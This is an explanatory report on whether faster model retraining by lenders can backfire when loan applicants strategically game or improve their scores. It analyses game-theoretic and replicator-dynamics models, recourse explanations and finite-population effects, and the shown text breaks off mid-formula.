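# Whether Faster Adaptation by Decision-Makers Can Backfire: Algorithms and the Populations They Score

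## What it means to adapt faster, and how two adapting sides are modelled

Lenders, online platforms and public agencies use algorithms to score people, then use the scores to decide who gets a loan, whose page appears near the top of a search or which household receives a benefit. People who know or guess how a score works often change their behaviour to get a better one. The organisation then updates its algorithm, and people adjust again.

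A bank computes a credit score from each loan application and lends to everyone above a threshold of, say, 600 points. An applicant with a score of 580 has heard that holding several credit cards raises a score, so she opens three, reaches 610 and gets the loan. Other applicants do the same. Some months later, the bank notices that borrowers just above 600 default more often than it expected from its old data, so it retrains, meaning it updates its model or threshold on newer data. The threshold rises to 640, and the next applicant has to find another way to qualify. The bank is the decision-maker, the party that scores people and can change its rule, and the people it scores are the population. The question is whether a decision-maker can end up worse off by going through this cycle faster.

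### Why speed looks like an advantage

Most people who run such systems would expect the opposite. They treat an old model as a liability because, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) explains, a model becomes less accurate on newer data when the world has changed since its training. Engineers call this change concept drift, and *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes continuous retraining as a commonly known remedy. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google guide for engineers, tells readers to find out how much performance they lose by using a model that is a day, a week or a quarter old. In this literature, the main reason to retrain less often is the computing and staff time required.

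If a population does not react to a decision-maker's model, being able to adapt faster cannot hurt the decision-maker, apart from the cost of computing and the risk of fitting noise in a small recent sample. Suppose incomes in a region fall for reasons unrelated to the bank that lends there. Tomorrow's applicants will be the same people with the same finances whichever model the bank uses today. A bank that can retrain every night can also choose to retrain only once a year, and so do exactly as well as a bank that retrains annually.

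This argument fails once applicants respond to the bank, because each update then changes the applications the bank sees next. Even if each update is right for that day's data, the series of updates may lead to an outcome the bank does not want.

### Gaming and improvement

The applicant with the new credit cards raised her score without becoming any more able to repay. This is gaming, which means changing the algorithm's inputs without changing the quality it is meant to measure. If she had found a better-paid job instead, her score might have risen by the same 30 points, but that would be improvement, because she would also have become a safer borrower.

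Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, illustrate gaming with the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with a student's success at school. A school could in theory use this number to select students, but parents who learned of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

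A model can separate faking from improving exactly. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, give each loan applicant two numbers, such as a real income and a declared income. Faking takes little effort and raises only the declared number, while improving takes a lot of effort and raises both. The distinction is harder to make outside a model, and even researchers blur it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions that feed back into their own inputs. They warn that many papers on strategic responses assume people's real qualifications change, when the researchers often mean that only the observable features do.

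The difference between gaming and improvement matters to the bank because they lead to different lending outcomes. A loan is a true positive if the borrower repays and a false positive if the borrower defaults. A rejection is a true negative if the applicant would have defaulted and a false negative if the applicant would have repaid. Gaming by people who cannot repay produces false positives, while improvement produces true positives, which benefit both the bank and the borrower.

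The bank can see when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the data on which it retrains omits false negatives. Pagan and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where an employer learns only about the skills of the people it hired. If the bank raises its threshold after a run of defaults, it may therefore reduce its visible errors by making more that its data doesn't record.

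### A game with one move each

Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification, the problem of designing a classifier when its subjects alter their features to get a favourable decision. They model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may then change his features at a cost both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that her classification of the changed features matches the true classification of the original ones. The model therefore treats every change as gaming, because no change affects Contestant's true classification.

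The game ends after each player has moved once. Contestant's reply is immediate and as good as it can be, so the model has no way to represent faster adaptation. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, make this criticism of both the model and the work that followed it. Later researchers let the decision-maker try one rule after another and learn from the results, but mostly still treated the population's response as instantaneous. The formulation is still common. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), for example, presents strategic classification as a game in which Contestant always gives his best reply to a published classifier.

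### Four meanings of "faster"

Researchers who assign a speed to each side use the word to mean different things, and the differences are easy to miss.

In continuous-time models, the side that adapts faster has a higher rate of change. Couto and colleagues multiply the equation for the banks by a relative speed, r, so at r = 2 the banks adapt twice as fast as the applicants. Only the ratio of the two speeds matters here, because if both sides doubled their speed, the system would follow the same path in half the time.

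Speed can also mean how many updates one side makes for each update of the other. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, the faster side makes a fixed number of updates, τ, between moves of the slower side. In their example, an operator retrains a spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, so τ is about 84. When τ is large, the faster side has nearly finished adjusting before the slower side moves again.

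A third meaning of adapting faster is a shorter delay between observing and acting. *When to Retrain* (2026) stresses that retraining takes time, and that the old model keeps making predictions on changed data until the new one is in service. A lender usually waits longer for loan outcomes than for retraining, since even a bank that retrains every night has to wait to learn whether last month's borrowers will repay.

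Finally, a side may take a larger step at each update. Suppose the threshold is 600 and the best threshold for the latest data is 640. The bank can go straight to 640, or go a quarter of the way and stop at 610. Step size is independent of update frequency, since a bank may take tiny steps every day or move all the way to the new best threshold once a year. Zrnic and colleagues therefore treat step size and τ as separate quantities.

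In a smooth continuous-time model, doubling the size of each step and doubling the number of steps have similar effects, since both roughly double the rate of change. Their effects differ when the changes are large, separate jumps. Reducing delay is different from both. In the equations of Couto and colleagues, banks respond at each moment to the applicants of that same moment, so a finding about r doesn't show what a bank would gain by getting its repayment data sooner.

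### Leaders and followers in a small game

A game with two players and two actions each is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues, 2018) uses a textbook case in which two people, here called Ann and Ben, want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Ben prefers a film. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

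| | Ben: opera | Ben: film |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: film** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player is doing. If Ben is at the opera, Ann's best response is the opera, which gives her 3, while the film would give her 0. If he is at the film, her best response is the film. The two outcomes in which they meet are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

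Which of the two they reach may depend on who moves first. If Ann buys a nonrefundable opera ticket and Ben sees her do it, his best response is to come along, and she gets 3. If Ben buys a ticket first, she gets 2, so committing first gains her one point over following. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The player who commits first is the leader, and the one who responds is the follower.

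In other games, commitment does more than pick between equilibria. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a game in which a player gets 1 if both sides choose at the same time. She gets 2 if she can commit to an action that would otherwise never be in her interest, and close to 2.5 if she can commit to choosing at random with fixed odds. The other player must see the commitment, and it must be impossible to undo. Just announcing a choice wouldn't help her in that game, because she would gain by going back on it and the other player knows this.

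von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general result of this kind: a leader who can commit to such random mixtures does at least as well as she would if both sides moved at once. The follower may pay for it. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, worked out exactly when, in two-by-two games, the follower ends up worse off than at any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

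Leading does not always beat following. The general result compares leading with moving at the same time, not with following. Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In games generally, a player may prefer either role. Leading is connected to speed because a threshold that the bank keeps for a year works as a commitment, while one it revises every night hardly does. Zrnic and colleagues go further and argue that how often each side updates, relative to the other, determines who leads.

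### The same game played by two populations

Best responses require people to calculate, but many models of adaptation assume only that people drift towards whatever has been working well. Suppose there are large populations of Anns and Bens, and each Ann is matched with a Ben at random. Let x be the share of Anns who choose the opera and y the share of Bens who do. An Ann gets an average payoff of 3y at the opera and 2(1 − y) at the film, so she does better at the opera whenever y is above 2/5. A Ben does better at the opera whenever x is above 3/5.

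Replicator dynamics are equations in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average. For this game, with a relative speed r for the Anns, they come to

dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)(5y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

The last bracket in each line is the payoff advantage of the opera. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all Anns behave alike, because then there is nobody with a different strategy to copy.

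A fixed point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. This game has five fixed points: the four corners, where each population is uniform, and the mixed state x = 3/5, y = 2/5. Only two are stable, the corner with everybody at the opera and the corner with everybody at the film. In the mixed state, both actions give each side the same payoff, 1.2, but almost any small disturbance moves the system towards one of the two stable corners.

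A stable point's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends at that point. The boundary between two basins is called a separatrix. When both populations adapt at the same speed, the separatrix in this game is the straight line x + y = 1. Everyone ends up at the opera if the system starts above that line, and at the film if it starts below.

Changing r does not move any of the five fixed points, since it only multiplies a quantity that is already zero there, but it does bend the separatrix. Suppose that 80 per cent of Anns and 25 per cent of Bens begin at the opera. So few Bens are there that Anns earn more at the film and start to leave, while so many Anns are there that Bens earn more at the opera and start to arrive. If the share of Bens at the opera rises past 2/5 before the share of Anns falls below 3/5, the remaining Anns have reason to stay, the others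 return, and every Ann finally earns 3. If the share of Anns falls below 3/5 first, the Bens turn back, and every Ann finally earns 2. At equal speeds, the Bens reach their threshold first. If the Anns adapt more than about 1.93 times as fast as the Bens, they leave the opera too soon, and each finally earns 2 instead of 3.

Some other starting states reverse the result. If 30 per cent of Anns and 65 per cent of Bens start at the opera, everyone ends up at the film when both groups adapt at the same speed. If Anns adapt twice as fast as Bens, they switch to the opera before too many Bens leave it, and they earn 3.

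### What counts as backfiring

Faster adaptation backfires when it leaves a party worse off than it would have been if it had adapted more slowly, with everything else unchanged. From the first starting state, the fast Anns earn 2 and the Bens earn 3. Speed has backfired because slower Anns, facing the same Bens from the same start, would have earned 3, not because the Bens earned more. Similarly, a bank may do worse than its applicants at every speed and still be right to speed up, if it loses less that way.

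The definition doesn't specify where the system starts. One option is to compare the sizes of the basins, meaning the share of all starting states from which a party ends at the outcome it prefers. At equal speeds, half of the starting states lead to the opera and half to the film. As the Anns' speed grows without limit, the separatrix flattens towards the line y = 2/5, and the opera's share rises to three fifths. By this measure speed helps the Anns, although it hurts them from the first of the two starting states above. The measure also weights all starting states equally for the modeller's convenience, whereas a real bank already has a threshold and a particular set of applicants, and needs to know how speed affects the outcome from there.

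## Banks and loan applicants: faster retraining that leaves the banks worse off

In the game between the Anns and the Bens, changing the relative speed moved the boundary between two basins of attraction but not the fixed points. Couto and colleagues found the same in a model of lending. The faster the banks retrain relative to their applicants, the more starting states lead to an outcome in which banks lend to people who have faked their applications and will default.

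### The lending game

In the model, a large population of banks meets a large population of loan applicants at random. Each bank sets its score threshold at either Medium or High. Couto and colleagues dropped a third threshold, Low, because a Low bank accepts everybody and never earns more than a Medium one.

An applicant is Good if she could repay a loan before changing anything, and Bad if she could not. The bank cannot see these labels. A Good applicant can apply as she is or adapt, which means spending effort to raise her score further although she already deserves the loan. A Bad applicant can fake a higher income or improve so that he can repay.

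A Medium bank accepts people who do any of these four things, because it can't tell a faker from someone who has really improved. A High bank accepts only Good applicants who adapt. Its threshold is too high for fakers, but also for Good applicants who change nothing and Bad applicants who have really improved.

A bank gains ρ from a loan that the borrower repays, loses λ on one that defaults, and gets nothing from a rejection. An applicant gains b from a loan, loses c_I by adapting or improving, and loses c_F by faking, where c_F < c_I < b. The table gives the bank's payoff first and the applicant's second. The numbers in brackets are from the speed experiment, where ρ = 20, λ = 50, b = 50, c_I = 5 and c_F = 1.

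| | Good, does not adapt | Good, adapts | Bad, fakes | Bad, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium bank** | ρ, b (20, 50) | ρ, b − c_I (20, 45) | −λ, b − c_F (−50, 49) | ρ, b − c_I (20, 45) |
| **High bank** | 0, 0 (0, 0) | ρ, b − c_I (20, 45) | 0, −c_F (0, −1) | 0, −c_I (0, −5) |

A bank would choose the Medium threshold if it knew an applicant was Good and had not adapted, and High if it knew the applicant was a faker, but it has to choose one threshold for both.

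### Three equations

Let x be the share of banks with a Medium threshold, y the share of Good applicants who do not adapt, and z the share of Bad applicants who fake. Let p_G be the proportion of all applicants who are Good. The replicator dynamics, with the terms of the first line rearranged to make them easier to read, are

dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)[ρ p_G y + ρ(1 − p_G)(1 − z) − λ(1 − p_G)z]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[c_I − b(1 − x)]

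dz/dt = z(1 − z)[c_I − c_F]

The bracket in the first line is the extra profit a bank makes by being Medium rather than High. A Medium bank profits from Good applicants who do not adapt and Bad ones who improve, all of whom a High bank would turn away, but it loses money on the fakers. In the second line, a Good applicant who does nothing saves c_I but loses the loan if she meets a High bank, which has probability 1 − x.

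The third bracket contains neither x nor y. Medium banks accept both fakers and improvers, and High banks reject both, so each bank gives a Bad applicant the same answer whether he fakes or improves. Because faking is cheaper, the share of fakers always rises, whatever the banks do.

### Two places where the system can settle

In one outcome that is stable for all the parameter values Couto and colleagues allow, all banks are High, all Good applicants adapt and all Bad applicants fake. No bank has a reason to switch to Medium, because it would keep the same Good borrowers and also lend to fakers who default.

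With equal numbers of Good and Bad applicants and ρ = 10, half of all decisions in this outcome are true positives and half are true negatives, so the banks make no mistakes. Couto and colleagues still call it highly undesirable, because every Good applicant adapts to prove something that was already true and no Bad applicant has a reason to improve. The social cost, which they define as the share of Good applicants who adapt, is at its maximum. When they ran the equations with these values from 8,000 evenly spaced starting states, every run ended in this outcome.

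A second stable outcome appears when there are enough Good applicants. In it, all banks are Medium, no Good applicant adapts and all Bad applicants fake. A bank that switched to High would reject everyone and earn nothing, so Medium survives as long as lending to everyone is profitable. That requires ρp_G to be larger than λ(1 − p_G), or

p_G > λ / (λ + ρ)

With ρ = 20 and λ = 50, both outcomes are stable if more than about 71 per cent of applicants are Good. The speed experiment meets this condition, with the proportion set at 85 per cent.

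It is easy to work out from the payoff table who prefers which.

| Average payoff | High / adapt / fake | Medium / not adapt / fake |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, per applicant | 17 | 9.5 |
| Good applicant | 45 | 50 |
| Bad applicant | −1 | 49 |

The Medium outcome costs banks 7.5 per applicant, all of it lost on the fakers (15 per cent of applicants at 50 each). Both kinds of applicant gain, and the total payoff is higher by 4.25 per applicant. With these numbers, a loan to a faker takes 50 from the bank and gives the faker 50, and he bears the small cost of faking in both outcomes. The net gain is therefore the effort that Good applicants no longer waste. The outcome is bad for the banks but not clearly bad overall, though the model is a poor guide to welfare because it values a defaulter's loan at its full worth to him.

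The Medium outcome, which Couto and colleagues call the banks' "least preferred outcome", is the worse of the two stable outcomes but not the worst possible. Banks would earn nothing if they were all High and no Good applicant adapted, and 20 per applicant if they were all Medium and every Bad applicant improved. Neither state lasts in this version of the model.

### What happens when the banks speed up

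When the banks adapt five times as fast (r = 5 instead of r = 1), the share of starting states that lead to the Medium outcome rises from 30 to 52 per cent, and the share that lead to the High outcome falls correspondingly.

Both outcomes are stable at either speed. Near the Medium outcome, for example, a small deviation by the banks shrinks at a rate of 9.5r, so a larger r only makes the banks return to that outcome sooner.

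If each starting state is equally likely, the banks' expected final earnings are 14.75 per applicant at r = 1 and 13.1 at r = 5. Faster retraining alone therefore reduces them by about 11 per cent. These figures exclude what the banks earn before the system reaches its final state.

A higher profit on good loans has a similar effect. With r = 1 and the same 85 per cent of Good applicants, doubling ρ from 10 to 20 doubles the Medium basin from 15 to 30 per cent. Banks that gain more from each repaid loan are more reluctant to turn Good applicants away, so they are more likely to end up in the Medium outcome. Unlike faster retraining, though, a higher ρ also raises what the banks earn per loan. At ρ = 10 they would make 1 per applicant in the Medium outcome and 8.5 in the High one, so they are better off with ρ = 20 whichever outcome they reach.

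### Why fast banks relax too soon

Couto and colleagues found the effect of speed by simulation. The explanation that follows is a calculation derived here from their equations.

Since all Bad applicants end up faking, suppose that they all do so from the start. A Medium bank then earns 9.5 per applicant whatever the Good applicants do, because it accepts everybody. A High bank earns 17 times the share of Good applicants who adapt. The equations become

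dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)(17y − 7.5)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(50x − 45)

Banks move towards Medium when more than about 44 per cent (7.5/17) of Good applicants are not adapting. Good applicants stop adapting when more than 90 per cent (45/50) of banks are Medium. Neither group shifts at x = 0.9 and y ≈ 0.44. This point is a saddle, an unstable fixed point like the mixed state in the game between the Anns and the Bens, and the separatrix runs through it.

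If both shares start above their balance points, each side's movement reinforces the other's, and the system goes to the Medium outcome. If both start below, it goes to the High outcome. Speed matters only when one share starts above and the other below, because the two sides then pull in opposite directions and the outcome depends on which share crosses its balance point first.

Suppose that 40 per cent of banks are Medium and 90 per cent of Good applicants are not adapting. A High bank earns 1.7 per applicant while a Medium bank earns 9.5, so High banks are under pressure to relax. Good applicants who are not adapting are under pressure to adapt, because six banks in ten reject them and they would gain 25 on average by adapting.

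At r = 1, the applicants change faster than the banks because they face a payoff difference of 25, against 7.8 for the banks. Once more than 56 per cent of applicants have adapted, High banks earn more than Medium banks. The banks that had started to relax then return to High, and every bank ends up earning 17. At r = 5, the banks' payoff difference is multiplied by five, to 39, so they change faster than the applicants. The banks relax before enough applicants have adapted, the share of Medium banks passes 90 per cent, and the Good applicants who had begun to adapt stop. Every bank ends up earning 9.5.

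Each bank's choice is reasonable when it is made, because the Medium threshold earns more at the start. But each bank that relaxes its threshold weakens the applicants' reason to adapt, and their adapting would have made the High threshold profitable. Slow banks are stuck for a while with a threshold that loses them money, which works like a Stackelberg leader's commitment because the applicants adjust to it.

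An exact formula for the separatrix exists. Shu and Fu (2022), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Bimatrix Games*, derived a quantity that stays constant along every path of a system of this form, when two populations have two strategies each and the payoffs do not change. With the lending numbers put in, it is

x^45 (1 − x)^5 / [y^7.5 (1 − y)^9.5]^r

The separatrix is made up of the two paths into the saddle, along which this quantity equals its value at the saddle. Solving for x gives the share of Medium banks above which the system ends in the Medium outcome.

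| | r close to 0 | r = 1 | r = 5 | r very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Medium banks needed if 90% of Good applicants are not adapting | 90% | 60.5% | 21.1% | almost none |
| Share of Medium banks needed if 30% of Good applicants are not adapting | 90% | 94.4% | 97.8% | practically all |
| Share of all starting states that lead to the Medium outcome | 10% | about 17% | about 28% | 56% |

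The effect can be strong. In the row for 90 per cent, about 60 per cent of banks must already be Medium for the system to end there at r = 1, but about 21 per cent are enough at r = 5.

In the row for 30 per cent, faster retraining helps the banks. In this case, 96 per cent of banks start at Medium and 70 per cent of Good applicants are adapting anyway, perhaps because banks used to be stricter. At r = 1, the applicants notice that they no longer need to adapt and stop, and the banks stay Medium. At r = 5, before the applicants stop, the banks notice that most Good applicants would pass a High threshold. They raise the threshold and end up with 17 instead of 9.5.

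The basin sizes in the last row are smaller than the 30 and 52 per cent that Couto and colleagues report, because their count includes starting states in which many Bad applicants improve. While fewer than about 29 per cent of Bad applicants fake, a Medium bank earns more than a High one whatever the Good applicants do, so fast banks switch from High to Medium. By the time faking has spread, the Good applicants have stopped adapting, and a bank that went back to High would lose them. The calculation with z fixed at 1 leaves out this second way for speed to backfire.

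### When speed would help the banks

Comparing the two extreme retraining speeds gives a simple condition for whether faster retraining helps or hurts the banks. This condition, too, is derived in this report, for starting states in which all Bad applicants fake.

If banks hardly move, Good applicants settle on their best response to whatever mixture of thresholds they find. They stop adapting only if the share of High banks is below c_I/b, so the Medium basin has size c_I/b, or 10 per cent. If banks move almost instantly, they all become Medium whenever y starts above its balance point, which is λ(1 − p_G)/(ρp_G). The Medium basin then has size 1 − λ(1 − p_G)/(ρp_G), or 56 per cent. Going from one extreme to the other therefore hurts the banks only if

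c_I/b < 1 − λ(1 − p_G)/(ρp_G)

The quantity on the left is the cost of adapting as a fraction of the loan's value. When adapting is cheap, Good applicants give in even if only a modest number of banks are strict. Banks that hold out then nearly always get the outcome they want, and they lose this advantage by becoming fast. When adapting is expensive, Good applicants hold out, so slow banks have less to lose by becoming fast. If adapting cost 30 instead of 5, the slow-bank basin would be 60 per cent and the fast-bank basin still 56 per cent, and speed would help the banks slightly.

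The right-hand side depends on how profitable it is to lend to everyone. With λ = 50, 85 per cent Good applicants and c_I/b = 0.1, the Medium outcome is stable once ρ exceeds about 8.8, but faster retraining starts to hurt the banks only above about 9.8. At ρ = 10 the two basins are 10 and 12 per cent, so retraining speed hardly matters by this measure. The large effect at ρ = 20 depends on lending being so profitable that banks would still make a comfortable profit if they accepted every faker.

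When all starting states are counted, speed probably hurts the banks for a wider range of parameters than the inequality implies, because starting states with many honest improvers add to the fast-bank basin but not to the slow-bank one.

### If Medium banks could catch fakers

Couto and colleagues then changed one entry in the payoff table so that medium banks reject fakers. In that case the bank gets 0 instead of −λ, and the faker gets −c_F.

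A Medium bank now accepts every applicant who can repay and nobody else, so it is never worse off than a High bank, and the share of Medium banks rises from almost any state. Faking is better than improving only when fewer than 8 per cent of banks are Medium. Otherwise, the improver's better chance of a loan is worth the extra cost. With half the applicants Good and ρ = 10, 96 per cent of starting states lead to the best outcome in the model: Medium banks, Good applicants who do not adapt and Bad applicants who improve. The social cost rises at first, while High banks remain, and then falls to zero.

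Faster adaptation by banks cannot backfire in this version. Because Medium banks never earn less, faster banks only become Medium sooner. This encourages Good applicants to stop adapting and Bad ones to improve, and both changes make Medium even more profitable. Speed was dangerous in the original game because banks relaxed their standards for the sake of their Good applicants and let in the fakers too.

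Couto and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that a bank catches every faker. Real banks catch some and miss others. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) presents an earlier model with a single bank, in which the chance of being caught rises with the size of the lie and a parameter sets how good the bank is at catching people. The paper found that effective detection makes it less risky to explain decisions to applicants. Nobody has worked out how good detection has to be before faster retraining stops hurting the banks.

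### If strict banks told applicants what to change

Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they could change to get a better result after an algorithm rejects them. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a homeowner whose bank refuses him a loan for renovations. He may want to know why, and also what to do about it.

In the third version of the lending model, Medium banks are again unable to spot fakers, but High banks offer recourse. A Bad applicant who improves now gets a loan from them too, so that the bank earns ρ and the applicant b − c_I. High banks still catch everyone who fakes. The equations for the banks and the Bad applicants become

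dx/dt = r · x(1 − x)[ρ p_G y − λ(1 − p_G)z]

dz/dt = z(1 − z)[c_I − c_F − b(1 − x)]

Faking no longer always pays. It beats improving only if more than 92 per cent of banks are Medium.

When half the applicants are Good, ρ = 10 and every share starts at one half, the system ends with about 65 per cent High banks and 35 per cent Medium ones. All Good applicants adapt, and recourse gets all Bad applicants to improve. Every applicant can then repay and every bank accepts them all, so the two kinds of bank earn the same and can coexist, but the social cost is still at its maximum.

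Starting states with many Medium banks and many improvers lead to cycles instead. When nearly all banks are Medium, Bad applicants stop improving and start to fake. Banks lose money and become stricter, which makes improving worthwhile again. But by then the Good applicants have stopped adapting, and strict banks lose their business, so the banks become less strict and the cycle starts over. The cycle goes around a point at which 92 per cent of banks are Medium and 20 per cent of Bad applicants fake. The cycles occur only when p_G is below λ/(λ + ρ), where the Medium outcome is not stable.

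These cycles neither die out nor grow, because the system conserves a quantity like the one Shu and Fu derived. According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), Hofbauer proved that replicator equations for two populations with fixed payoffs are Hamiltonian, which means they behave like a pendulum without friction. A small change in the equations, such as a delay before banks react, could make the cycles spiral inwards or outwards, so there is little reason to expect exactly repeating cycles in a real loan market.

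Banks earn less in the cycles than in the steady state with 65 per cent High banks, although Couto and colleagues consider the cycles better because Good applicants do not have to adapt. A calculation made for this report from the same equations gives banks 10 per applicant in the steady state and an average of 4 over a cycle, less than the 5 they would earn in the original game without recourse. Good applicants gain little from the cycles, averaging 46 instead of 45, since a High bank still sometimes rejects them. Bad applicants average 45 either way.

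Recourse gives the banks more to lose by adapting too quickly. Couto and colleagues found that raising r makes more starting states lead to cycles but doesn't change the average over each cycle, so faster banks are more likely to end up with 4 instead of 10. Where the Medium outcome is stable, a higher r makes more starting states lead to it, as in the original game, but the banks now lose more by ending up there. With 85 per cent Good applicants and ρ = 20, banks with recourse earn 20 per applicant in the better outcome and still only 9.5 in the Medium one.

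### Whether the advice survives retraining

The recourse version assumes that an applicant who follows the bank's advice gets the loan. In practice, the bank may retrain its model before he reapplies, and the advice itself may cause the new model to reject him.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, using the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The company could advise a rejected candidate to get the degree or to be more active on GitHub. He would learn something from the degree, but GitHub activity is easy to fake with a tool that submits trivial changes every day. If many candidates do this, the retrained model will learn to ignore GitHub, and candidates who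 followed the advice to be more active there will get no credit for it.

König and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to advise applicants. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. Causal recourse gives the easiest action that would reverse it, taking into account how one feature affects another. Improvement-focused recourse gives the easiest action that would make the applicant qualified. In a test based on real college admissions data, they retrained the model on a mixture of old applicants and applicants who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate of those who had followed it then fell by nearly 80 per cent for the first two methods. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any of their tests.

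These tests made gaming the easier choice, which is also the assumption in the lending model. Similarly, Avasarala and Gupta (2026) conclude in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* that advice that ignores causes encourages gaming, which makes the model less accurate, and that retraining then makes the advice useless.

Even candidates who honestly improve can be rejected once the model is retrained. König and colleagues construct a case in which the company rejects only candidates with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to work less well on their own. When these candidates come back with degrees, they are better than they were but worse than the people who already had degrees, so a degree becomes a weaker sign of a good candidate. If only 20 per cent of the retraining data comes from candidates who followed the advice to get a degree, the retrained model rejects everyone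 with a degree, including those who had one all along.

The advice can fail even if the scoring model is not retrained. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that when people compete for a limited number of places, the score needed for acceptance can rise if many of them follow the advice. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes advice that remains valid for a set period, so that applicants have time to act on it.

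Couto and colleagues leave all of this out, because in their model an improved applicant is always good enough for a High bank that offers recourse. If a bank's advice often fails, a Bad applicant has less reason to improve, and the benefit of recourse shrinks. This problem seems especially likely when a bank retrains faster than people can raise their incomes or pay off their debts, though none of these researchers varied the speed of retraining.

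### How much weight the result can bear

Couto and colleagues used illustrative values for ρ, λ, b and the two costs instead of fitting the model to data, and nobody has measured r for real banks and borrowers. The result shows that faster retraining can hurt banks, but not how often it does.

The meaning of r = 1 depends on the choice of units, so equal speed is not a natural reference point. In replicator dynamics, a population changes at a rate proportional to its payoff differences, so multiplying both ρ and λ by five has the same effect on the banks' behaviour as raising r from 1 to 5. The finding about the direction of change as r increases holds for any choice of units.

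The strategies are also few and fixed. A real bank could set its threshold anywhere between Medium and High, or ask for payslips from applicants near the threshold. Couto and colleagues argue that letting both types of applicant choose freely between doing nothing, faking and improving would not change their conclusions. They do not extend this argument to a continuous range of thresholds, and they name this as a limitation. With such a range, banks might be able to lower their thresholds slightly without approving all the fakers at once, which could weaken the trap.

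Applicants in the model copy successful behaviour from anyone in their population, whereas real people learn mostly from those they know. Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *The impact of transparency and imitation over complex networks in strategic classification*, found that when people copied the most extreme behaviour among their contacts, those with more contacts changed their features more, and gaming increased more than honest improvement did. Applicants in a closely connected community may therefore respond faster or more strongly than the lending model assumes, which would make the banks slower relative to applicants.

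The most important restriction is that r describes all banks together, and the model gives a single bank no reason to retrain less often. Applicants respond to the overall share of Medium banks, which one bank does not affect in a very large population. When 90 per cent of Good applicants are not adapting, as in the earlier example, a bank that stays High gives up 7.8 per applicant for as long as it waits. If the other banks are fast, they switch to Medium anyway, the applicants never adapt, and the slow bank loses money without gaining anything later. If the other banks are slow, the applicants will adapt whatever this bank does, so it does best by lending at Medium now and switching to High later. Either way, the bank gains by being fast, even though all the banks do worse when all of them are fast, so they face a collective action problem.

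Research on competition between firms suggests the same. *Performative Power* (2022) analyses how much a firm can steer the people it scores through its choice of algorithm. In a model where people always go to the firm that offers them more, competition between just two firms can reduce each one's power to zero. *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares a firm without such power to a price taker, a seller too small to influence the market price. Such a firm can only do its best under current conditions. A monopoly has the most power, so a dominant lender might gain by holding its threshold steady where a small one would not.

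Applicants in the lending model cannot choose between banks, and this assumption favours strict banks. If they could choose, a Good applicant would go straight to a Medium bank, as long as one existed, and have no need to adapt. High banks would then gain nothing by holding out, however long they did so, unless nearly all of them held out together.

Zrnic and colleagues studied a single decision-maker and found that it could gain from being faster. Couto and colleagues suggest that their own result may differ because they modelled many competing banks. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026) replaced the lending model's infinite population of banks with as few as ten and found that the number of banks also matters within that model.

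## A few lenders and many borrowers: the same model with chance events

In the lending model with infinite populations, the starting state determines which stable outcome banks and applicants reach, and once there, they stay. Real markets have a limited number of lenders, and lenders sometimes change their policies by chance. A bank may try a stricter threshold because a new manager likes it, and a few competitors may copy it before anyone knows whether it is profitable. If there are only ten lenders, that can be enough to move the market across the separatrix, toward a different stable outcome.

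When such accidents keep happening, where the system is likely to be depends on how hard each outcome is to leave, and the size of a basin is no longer a good guide. Suppose that each month a market in outcome A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to outcome B, and a market in B has a 1 in 3,000 chance of moving back. In the long run the market spends three quarters of its time in B, wherever it began, even if A's basin covers nearly all the starting states.

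The idea is established in economics. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) added continual random changes of strategy, called mutations, to a game with a finite number of players. This drastically reduced the number of equilibria that could last.

### How a new strategy takes over

In their finite-population paper, Couto and colleagues keep the payoff table of the lending model but lower the banks' gain from a repaid loan, ρ, to 15. At each step, a random bank or applicant compares itself with another of its own kind and may copy it. The probability of copying is

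1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

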